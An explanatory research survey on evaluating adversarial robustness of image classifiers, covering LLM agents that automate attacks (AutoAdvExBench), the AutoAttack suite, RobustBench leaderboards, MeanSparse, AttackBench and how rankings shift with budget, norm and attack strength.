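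Adapting an attack takes expert time, so automating it would help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 46 that described different image defences and had code they could run. These papers gave 51 real implementations, because some had more than one defence or more than one version of the code. The team added 24 published defences that had been rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to read.

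An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and read the results, receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. It must return altered images, with the changes kept within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attack counts as a success if it cuts the model's ordinary accuracy by more than half, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the standard adversarially trained model had 87.25% ordinary accuracy and 44.45% under AutoAttack, just over half its ordinary accuracy.

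The agent works through four tasks in order. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran the model for 31 of the 51 real defences, made it differentiable for 22, carried out a single-step attack for 13 and extended that attack to PGD for 11. Most failures came before any attack began. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding errors.

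The preprint and the conference version give different success rates.

| Attacker | Version | Teaching defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | conference | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | conference | 87% | 37% |

The preprint's main figures are for single agents. For the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added a newer model, Opus 4, and led with the result for several agents combined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same scores in both versions, so the increase in the main figures doesn't seem to come from easier defences or a looser definition of success.

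Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Success on tidy code therefore poorly predicts success on the code developers actually have. The latest model in the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have become much better at long programming tasks since mid-2025, so agents can probably do better than 37% now.

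### Equal effort or accurate scores

Adapting the attack to each model makes every score more accurate, but it also makes the scores harder to compare because the models are no longer tested in the same way. If a tester spends a month attacking model A and a day attacking model B, B may score higher only because the tester spent less time looking for its errors. The tester's skill also affects the result, and developers may stop sooner when they are attacking the model they hope to release.

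Using the same attack on every model avoids these differences and lets anyone repeat the test and check the results. It also takes far less work when there are many models to compare. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that uneven computing budgets and unverified attack code can bias robustness tests.

But using the same attack on every model can favour the models whose errors it is worst at finding. AutoAttack used the same 4,900 steps on all three dummy-class models, yet it overestimated their robustness by at least 29, 26 and 10 points, and DAWA ranked them in the opposite order. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed and tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so those attacks may work poorly on new ones. Designers can also improve a model's results against a fixed attack without making the model more robust.

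Real attackers have no reason to spend equal time on every model. Athalye and colleagues point out that if finding an adversarial example takes one second on one model and ten seconds on another, the second model is no more robust. The time an attack takes can matter to some attackers, but a score for robustness within a budget doesn't measure it.

Testers can combine the two approaches by running a common attack on every model first and then adapting it to each one. They combine the results image by image and try each new attack on the other models wherever it applies. They can use the same stopping rule for every model instead of the same number of hours. For example, they can continue until the checks pass and doubling the work finds no new errors.

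When testers attack one model harder than another, each score is still an upper bound on that model's true robust accuracy, but the ranking may be wrong. If the leading model was attacked less, more work on it might remove its lead. If it was attacked harder, more work on the other model could only widen the gap. Readers can tell which case applies if the report gives the hours, steps and kinds of attack used on each model.

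Agents could make it cheap enough to adapt attacks to every candidate model with the same large effort. In the *AutoAdvExBench* preprint, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. But an equal budget would not ensure an equally thorough search. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version did not contain. A classifier written in that version would have looked more robust than an identical one in newer code.

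## Standard attack suites and the leaderboards built on them

An attack suite is a fixed set of attacks that a tester runs in the same way on every model. The standard one is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get scores that were too high, and thought this happened because testers had to choose new settings for every new defence. They therefore designed AutoAttack to have no settings for the tester to choose.

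### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks are forms of automatic projected gradient descent (APGD). In ordinary PGD the tester picks a step size, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and shortens them to refine the result when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step size at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far.

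The two forms of APGD differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when a model's scores are extreme. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being another name for the class scores. In its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z<sub>y</sub> is the score of the correct class, and z<sub>(1)</sub> and z<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 8 for cat (the correct class), 5 for dog and 2 for truck, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so inflated scores no longer weaken the attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and runs 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class.

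The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards the nearest point on it, and repeats this while staying close to the original image. AutoAttack counts the result as an error only if the perturbation is within the budget.

Square, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss improves. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

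### Counting the survivors

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without any attack and all four attacks fail to change that. To save time, it runs each attack only on the images the model has classified correctly so far. For example, if a model gets one of ten images wrong without any attack, the first attack runs only on the other nine.

| Attack | Errors it would cause alone | Accuracy if run alone | Images left to attack | New errors | Accuracy so far |
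|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 2–10 | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 50% | 5–10 | 5, 6 | 40% |
| FAB | 2, 3, 5 | 60% | 7–10 | none | 40% |
| Square | 2, 7 | 70% | 7–10 | 7 | 30% |

The classifier labels only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under all four attacks, so the attacked accuracy is 30%, although no single attack brings it below 50%. Square is the weakest of the four here but still finds an error that the others miss. Averaging the four accuracies would give 60%, which overstates accuracy against an attacker who can use whichever attack works. An earlier benchmark, DeepSec, drew criticism for averaging this way.

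Croce and Hein's results for real models show how much measured accuracy can differ between attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with perturbation budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
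| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

FAB caused no errors on the k-Winners-Take-All network, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, while Square did better than any gradient attack. The adversarially trained model was the least robust of the three CIFAR-10 models by the published figures but the most robust under the suite.

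AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and 0.03 points higher for the other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. On average, the suite took about as much computation as the original evaluations, and Croce and Hein did not adapt it to any of these defences.

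One MNIST model's designers had certified that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. The AutoAttack suite measured 93.96%, so it overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points.

### What RobustBench ranks and what it leaves out

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks individual trained models by their accuracy under the AutoAttack suite on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Separate rankings cover ℓ2 attacks and ordinary image damage such as blur or noise. Designers must publish a paper and submit the trained model, and the organisers run the attacks themselves.

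They exclude three kinds of defence because no standard attack is reliable on them:

- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. Gradient-free attacks work less well than gradient attacks normally do, and a smooth substitute has to suit the particular defence.
- Models with random components. Averaging the gradient is sometimes not enough, and because the answer may change from run to run, even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
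- Models that solve an optimization problem for each input. Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

RobustBench excludes classifiers that use thermometer encoding, random resizing or randomised smoothing, so a model's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is weak. Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a complete list.

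The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and a second column, "best known robust accuracy", shows the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached, since that suggests gradient masking. The rule came from the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square was run from 30 starting points instead of one.

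The warning works only if Square finds errors that the gradient attacks miss. The classifiers with dummy classes follow all three rules, yet AutoAttack, including Square, greatly overestimated their robustness.

In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget had a best known accuracy of 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models in this ranking and puts the leader, a large WideResNet-94-16 network with an added step called MeanSparse, at 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists the same network without MeanSparse as first, perhaps because it used an older copy of the leaderboard. It also names a WideResNet-70-16 as the leader on CIFAR-100 and a Swin-L network as the leader on ImageNet, but these two rankings are less certain because MeanSparse's designers have reported higher scores on both datasets (44.78% and 62.12%).

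### MeanSparse and its adaptive test

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies leading models from RobustBench instead of training a new network. It inserts an operation before each activation function, the step that makes a layer non-linear. For each channel, which is one of the feature maps a layer computes, the mean and standard deviation are measured over the training images. The operation then replaces any value within α standard deviations of the mean with the mean itself, and leaves other values unchanged. If the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 1 and α is 0.25, every value between 0.15 and 0.65 becomes 0.4. The idea is that small variations around the mean matter little for ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit them.

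On WideResNet-94-16 this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.05 points.

There are two reasons for caution. Inside the flat band the gradient is zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operation masks gradients. They also tried several values of α and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy under attack while leaving ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged. The results they give for this choice use APGD with cross-entropy, the first attack in AutoAttack, so they fitted the defence partly to the test later used to rank it.

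They did try an adaptive attack, which runs PGD with a penalty on changes to features inside the flat band. The penalty steers the search towards changes that the operation won't erase. They tested it on ResNet-18, a much smaller network, and not on the leaderboard model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the better of their two adaptive versions in each row. "APGD" here means both losses together.

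| ResNet-18 | Square | PGD, 50 steps | Adaptive PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.37 | 51.56 | 51.56 | 49.12 |
| MeanSparse, α = 0.20 | 60.30 | 53.89 | 53.56 | 50.37 |
| MeanSparse, α = 0.35 | 61.52 | 55.50 | 55.26 | 51.36 |

Amini and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement survives the adaptive attack, and the PGD columns support this. But the adaptive attack was weaker than plain APGD, which reduced accuracy by about three points more at α = 0.20. At that setting, the gain from MeanSparse was 2.9 points under Square, 2.3 under PGD, 2.0 under adaptive PGD and about 1.3 under APGD. The gain shrank as the attacks got stronger, which would be expected if masking accounted for part of it.

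The MeanSparse tests did not include BPDA, the usual attack on a flat step, or a transfer attack from the original network, which would have taken little compute. MeanSparse's lead over the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 is 157 of the 10,000 test images, so an adaptive attack that found 157 more errors on the modified model alone would eliminate it.

### Ranking the attacks

A suite's quality depends on both its attacks and the code that runs them. *AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, in more than 800 configurations, with five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers as targets. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for 1,000 steps if each step needs one of each. The benchmark wrapped each model in code that counted these passes. It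 also kept the best adversarial example from each run, regardless of what the attack returned.

To calculate its score, called optimality, the benchmark takes the smallest change that any attack found for each image, and these distances give a best robustness curve. It then compares the area under an attack's own curve, A, with the area under the best curve, A*:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

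Here ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, so ρε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is ten brightness levels, so that area is 9. If the best curve has area 4 and the attack's curve has area 5, the optimality is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8, or 80%. The final score is the average optimality across the models. A score of 100% would mean no other attack in the pool ever did better.

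Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently beat the other attacks. The gap was widest under the ℓ0 norm on CIFAR-10, where σ-zero scored 98.4%, the runner-up 85.3% and the fifth-placed attack 39.3%. Under ℓ∞, the targeted form of APGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% and 99.2%, which supports AutoAttack's choice of APGD as its main attack for the usual budget. None of the winning attacks used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several.

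The same attack could rank near the top in one library and near the bottom in another. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. By default, ART's version restarted the search five times while the original ran it once, so ART's version used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, another library's version of APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. Those two used different losses by default.

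### Small departures from the protocol

Running the full suite on a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes shorten it. Wang tested a new final layer for existing robust models that classifies an image by its distance to typical examples of each class. Wang attacked a quarter of the CIFAR test images, ran 40 steps instead of 100 and left out FAB. Wang estimates that the scores came out about 0.5 points higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. The unmodified WideResNet-94-16, for example, scored 74.1% in Wang's test and 73.71% on the leaderboard.

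Wang retested the original models with the same shortened suite, so the reported gains of 0.4 to 5.6 points on the two CIFAR datasets don't come from the change of protocol. Wang's scores are harder to compare with the leaderboard's. With the new layer, WideResNet-94-16 scored 76.4%, 1.1 points above MeanSparse, but the shorter protocol could account for about half of that difference, and sampling error on 2,500 images is larger than all of it.

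The half-point estimate also covers only the models that Wang tested. Wang left out FAB because it posed no threat to them, but in Croce and Hein's tests FAB was the strongest single attack on several models. On one, it reduced accuracy to 31.19%, while the next best attack reduced it to 33.61%.

Wang went further than the standard protocol in one respect. The new layer makes gradients unreliable, so Wang made adversarial images against two substitutes for it, the original final layer and a smoothed version of the new one, and tested them on the real model. An early design had seemed robust until adversarial examples made against the original final layer fooled it too.

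### The ordinary accuracy that robust models give up

RobustBench lists each model's ordinary accuracy, but not how accurate a model without robust training would have been. Bunzel looked up that accuracy for all 186 adversarially trained models in four rankings. The last column uses only models for which Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

| Ranking | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean attacked accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same architecture |
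|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The same-architecture figures better estimate how much robust training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs. The gap between the best robust model and the best ordinary model matters more to a developer who can choose any model. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and the best ordinary model 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors.

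Among the ten most robust models in each ranking, the average gap to the best ordinary model was smaller but still large, at about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

### Defences tuned to the test

The case for a shared suite is strong, since AutoAttack exposed years of inflated scores with modest computation. An earlier site, RobustML, instead collected claims about defences and relied entirely on volunteers to attack them, but according to Croce and colleagues, too few people volunteered.

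A more practical objection is that the standard budget is unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's images at 8/255 almost every time, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. That holds for an attacker who ignores the detector, but Pintor and colleagues found that an attack adapted to the detector can evade it as well as fool the classifier.

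Tuning is the more serious problem. Designers can run AutoAttack as often as they like during development and keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the model more robust. Croce and colleagues foresaw this and added a column for adaptive attacks, but it helps only for entries that someone has attacked in this way.

Ranking makes the problem worse even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose ten models each have a true robust accuracy of 60%, and their obscurity ranges from 0 to 9 points in one-point steps. The leaderboard would show scores from 60% to 69%, and the top model would be the one whose errors the suite was worst at finding. Real models also differ in true robustness, so the effect is weaker in practice, but a top score is still more likely than an average one to be too high. A developer with time for only one adaptive attack should therefore run it on the top-ranked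 model.

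## How rankings change with the size and kind of attack

A leaderboard like RobustBench ranks models at one perturbation budget, under one norm and with one suite of attacks. Changing any of these can change the order. A larger budget or another norm allows different perturbations, so a different model may actually be more robust. A stronger attack within the same budget finds more of the models' errors but doesn't change their true robustness.

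### Robustness curves that cross

Suppose testers attack two CIFAR-10 models at five budgets to plot their robustness curves, and get these accuracies:

| Budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 58% | 30% | 8% |
| Model B | 82% | 68% | 52% | 38% | 25% |

Classifier A leads classifier B by six points at the usual budget of 8/255 but trails it by eight points at 12/255. The ranking reverses because 28% of images need a change of between 8 and 12 brightness levels to cause an error in A, compared with 14% for B. A leaderboard at 8/255 counts all of these images as robust.

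Risse and colleagues argued for comparing whole curves in 2020, using published models that all had the same small architecture. The table gives attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. "Margin training" pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
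| Margin training with attacked images | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for all norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget and last at the largest. All three budgets are reasonable, since papers typically test CIFAR-10 models at budgets up to 10/255.

Risse and colleagues also proved that curves can cross any number of times. Given any two lists of budgets with none in common, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier makes fewer errors at every budget on the first list and the other makes fewer at every budget on the second. The inputs lie on a line, with one class on the left and the other on the right. One classifier's boundary is near the left group, so small changes cause errors only there, and the other's is near the right group. Each classifier's accuracy drops whenever the budget becomes large enough to push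 another input in the nearby group across the boundary. With suitable spacing between inputs, the classifier with fewer errors alternates as the budget grows.

In 2019 and 2020, researchers rarely checked whether the ranking of classifiers changed with the attack budget, the largest perturbation allowed. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in those years, 12 reported results for a single budget, five for a few, and only five for a wide range.

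### Thirty models at many budgets

Scionis and colleagues tested how much this matters for 30 published robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images per model under each of four norms (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞).

One study tested how much the standard ranking depends on its attack budget by running AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranking the models at each. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

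Some of these changes in rank need only a few images. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, the top three models scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, so nine images out of 1,000 separated first place from third. Other reversals involve much larger gaps. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks (C19 in the paper) led one trained against three norms (C9) by 71.1% to 58.9% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but fell behind it at larger budgets. On ImageNet, model I3 led I1 by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255, and that order also reversed at larger budgets.

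Scionis and colleagues used combinations of minimum-norm attacks to compute the curves. They built each combination greedily, repeatedly adding the attack or extra running time that brought the most improvement per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations on 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13. This check is worthwhile because, as Croce and colleagues noted, researchers kept trying new attacks on the same few public models, and some attacks may have overfitted to them. The largest combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known curve on all 13 held-out models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on ten under ℓ∞.

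### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues wanted a ranking that does not depend on a chosen budget. Their Defense Optimality Index divides the area under a model's robustness curve by the area under the "defence frontier". The frontier is the curve of an imaginary model that matches, on each image, whichever real model in the pool does best on that image.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average size of the smallest change found, with images that the model gets wrong from the start counted as zero. If d<sub>f</sub>(x) is the smallest change that the attacks found for model f on image x, the index is therefore

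$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{average of } d_f(x)}{\text{average of } \max_g d_g(x)}$$

where g runs over all the models in the pool. Here is an example with three images, where the distances are in brightness levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7.0 | 84% |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5.0 | 60% |
| Frontier | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8.3 | 100% |

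Adding a model C with distances of 1, 1 and 22 raises the frontier's average to 13.3, so A's index drops to 52.5% and B's to 37.5%, though neither model has changed. A stays ahead of B because the formula divides both averages by the same number. Adding models to the pool therefore changes the scores under a given norm but not the order of the models already there.

A new attack can change the ranking. If it fools A on image 2 with a change of 3 levels instead of 10, A's average falls to 4.7 and B takes the lead. The researchers' results show a small change of this kind under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, where a model labelled C15 ranked third with 4,000 queries per image and fourth with 8,000 or more. More searching can only lower a model's curve, but C9's index rose from 60.8% to 64.6% as queries increased from 4,000 to 12,000, because the frontier fell by more than C9's curve did. Six of the eight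 rankings (four norms on two datasets) stayed the same at all three levels of effort.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so the index can be badly wrong for a model that masks its gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding black-box attacks.

The index also involves a less visible choice of budget. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, and that point depends on the single hardest image. In the example, model C ranks first with an index of 60%, although a change of one brightness level fools it on two of the three images. Among the real CIFAR-10 models, C6 has the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, but it was third at 8/255, with 66.5% compared with 67.8% for two others. On ImageNet, I3 was first at 4/255 but is fourth by the index. For an attacker limited to 4/255, the ranking at that budget is the relevant one.

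### From one norm to another

A linear example shows how two models can swap places when the norm changes. Suppose two classifiers each compute a weighted sum of 100 input values, and both give a certain image a score of 0.5. A negative score would be an error. The first classifier gives every value a weight of 0.1. The second gives one value a weight of 1 and ignores the other 99.

| Distance to the decision boundary | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
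|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One weight of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value at once, which lowers the first classifier's score by ten times the size of the change and the second's by just the size of the change. An ℓ1 attacker can make only a fixed total change and concentrates it where the weight is largest, which lowers the second classifier's score more. The second classifier is therefore ten times as robust under ℓ∞, the first is ten times as robust under ℓ1, and they tie under ℓ2. Risse and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches or shrinks a single linear classifier's robustness curve. The amount differs between classifiers, so curves that cross under one norm may not cross under another.

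Deep networks also swap places. This table gives the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by the Defense Optimality Index:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ and in the bottom half under every other norm. C10 and C11 have the same designers and the same ResNet-18 architecture, but C10 was trained against ℓ∞. C10 ranks three places above C11 under ℓ∞ and 12 to 14 places below it under the other norms.

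The ImageNet rankings changed much less across norms than the CIFAR-10 rankings. The same five models formed the top half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and three of them were also the top three under ℓ∞. This may be largely because all ten ImageNet models had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, while the CIFAR-10 group included models trained against different norms. Developers have more reason to test several norms when the models they are comparing were trained in different ways.

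### Attacks unforeseen in training

A real attacker may not keep to any of these norms. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that designers were not supposed to use in training. One is an ℓ1 attack, another warps the image slightly, and the four new ones alter the image's JPEG coding, add fog, add snow, or cover the image with a striped texture called Gabor noise. Each one searches for the most harmful version of its effect. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and faint flakes chosen this way did more damage than heavy random snow.

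Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the benchmark compares each model with models trained against the same attack. A model's score for an attack is the sum of its accuracies at six attack sizes, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack. For example, a model that averages 30% accuracy where the models trained against the attack average 60% scores 50. The overall score is the average over the six unforeseen attacks.

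Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Here are five results, with ℓ∞ training budgets in brightness levels:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
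| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness to one kind of attack partly transferred to others. Mild ℓ∞ training tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, from 14.0 to 42.3. Harder ℓ∞ training raised the ℓ∞ score but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks, so a developer who picked the model with the best ℓ∞ score would have got less protection against them than the milder training gave. The best score on unforeseen attacks, 50.7, came from ℓ2 training and was still only about half of what specialized training achieved.

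The size of an unforeseen attack also matters. One model trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist image warping when the warps were small, but tests with larger warps showed that little of its robustness carried over to warping. Anyone can now train a model against the six attacks, so a high score is evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks only if the model's designers didn't train against them.

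### A different attack within the same limits

A ranking can also change when the attacker's limits stay the same but the attack runs for longer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, where "budget" means the number of attack steps. They tested 42 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features for other systems to use. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and ran PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, first for ten steps and then for 200.

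After ten attack steps, the encoder ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly, but after 200 steps this fell to 8.4%. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 encoders, the rank correlation between the score after ten steps and the size of the later drop was −0.006 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse), so the ten-step score did not help predict the drop.

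The short attack did contain a warning, which Huang and colleagues call drift. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 between the right class and the runner-up, and the gradient at the starting point predicts that one full-sized step will reduce it by 4. In one model, that step reduces the margin by 1 and ten smaller steps reduce it by 1.8. In another, the single step achieves only 0.2 but the ten steps again reach 1.8. Both images survive with a margin of 0.2. Drift is the extra reduction from the ten steps, divided by the predicted reduction:

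$$\frac{1.8 - 1}{4} = 0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.8 - 0.2}{4} = 0.4$$

The second model has higher drift because the attack on it depended more on following the gradient as it changed, and such an attack may well benefit more from further steps. Median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later fall in accuracy.

Using drift to choose which encoders to test with the long attack could save a lot of computation, since the long attack took 41 GPU-hours and the short one about two. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points under the long attack. If a tester had run it on only the 11 encoders with the highest drift, all 11 would have been among those 17. Running it on the 11 highest scorers would have found five of them, about as many as choosing at random. Most of these encoders had ordinary training, so the method might work less well on the adversarially trained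 models that lead the leaderboards.

Changing the whole protocol can also change the rankings. In *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models twice, once with a combination of the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and once with AutoAttack. Each score was a model's accuracy under attack divided by its ordinary accuracy. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.64, which the researchers call fairly high.

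That figure hides a difference between training methods that would matter to a developer. Nineteen models trained with a long recipe called A1, which uses no attacked images, averaged 0.47 under the simpler attacks, close to the 0.52 of 11 adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the A1 models fell to 0.05 while the adversarially trained models rose to 0.68. A stronger attack with the same budget should not raise a score, so the two protocols probably used different budgets as well as different attacks, and the 0.64 reflects both changes.

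Hesse and colleagues also combined robustness with eight other qualities, such as ordinary accuracy and fairness between classes, into an overall ranking. Switching to AutoAttack changed this ranking substantially, leaving only adversarially trained models in the top five. Almost all the other models scored near zero on robustness, so the few robust models were far enough above the average for robustness to dominate the total. The researchers therefore preferred the simpler attacks for their benchmark. For a developer who expects attacks, the near-zero scores are the more useful result.

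### When an attack can't run on every model

Some attacks do not work at all on some kinds of model. Decision trees, which many security products use, ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, so they have no gradient for an attack to follow. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) ran 12 basic attacks on security classifiers. The table gives the success rates of four of these attacks on network intrusion detectors. The first two use gradients, ZOO estimates gradients from the model's scores, and HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label.

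| Classifier | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | ZOO | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (MLP) | 99.48% | 97.67% | 2.32% | 76.56% |
| Logistic regression | 6.20% | 6.20% | 3.35% | 39.79% |
| Support vector machine | 97.93% | 1.55% | 2.58% | 99.74% |
| Decision tree | can't run | can't run | 99.74% | 99.74% |
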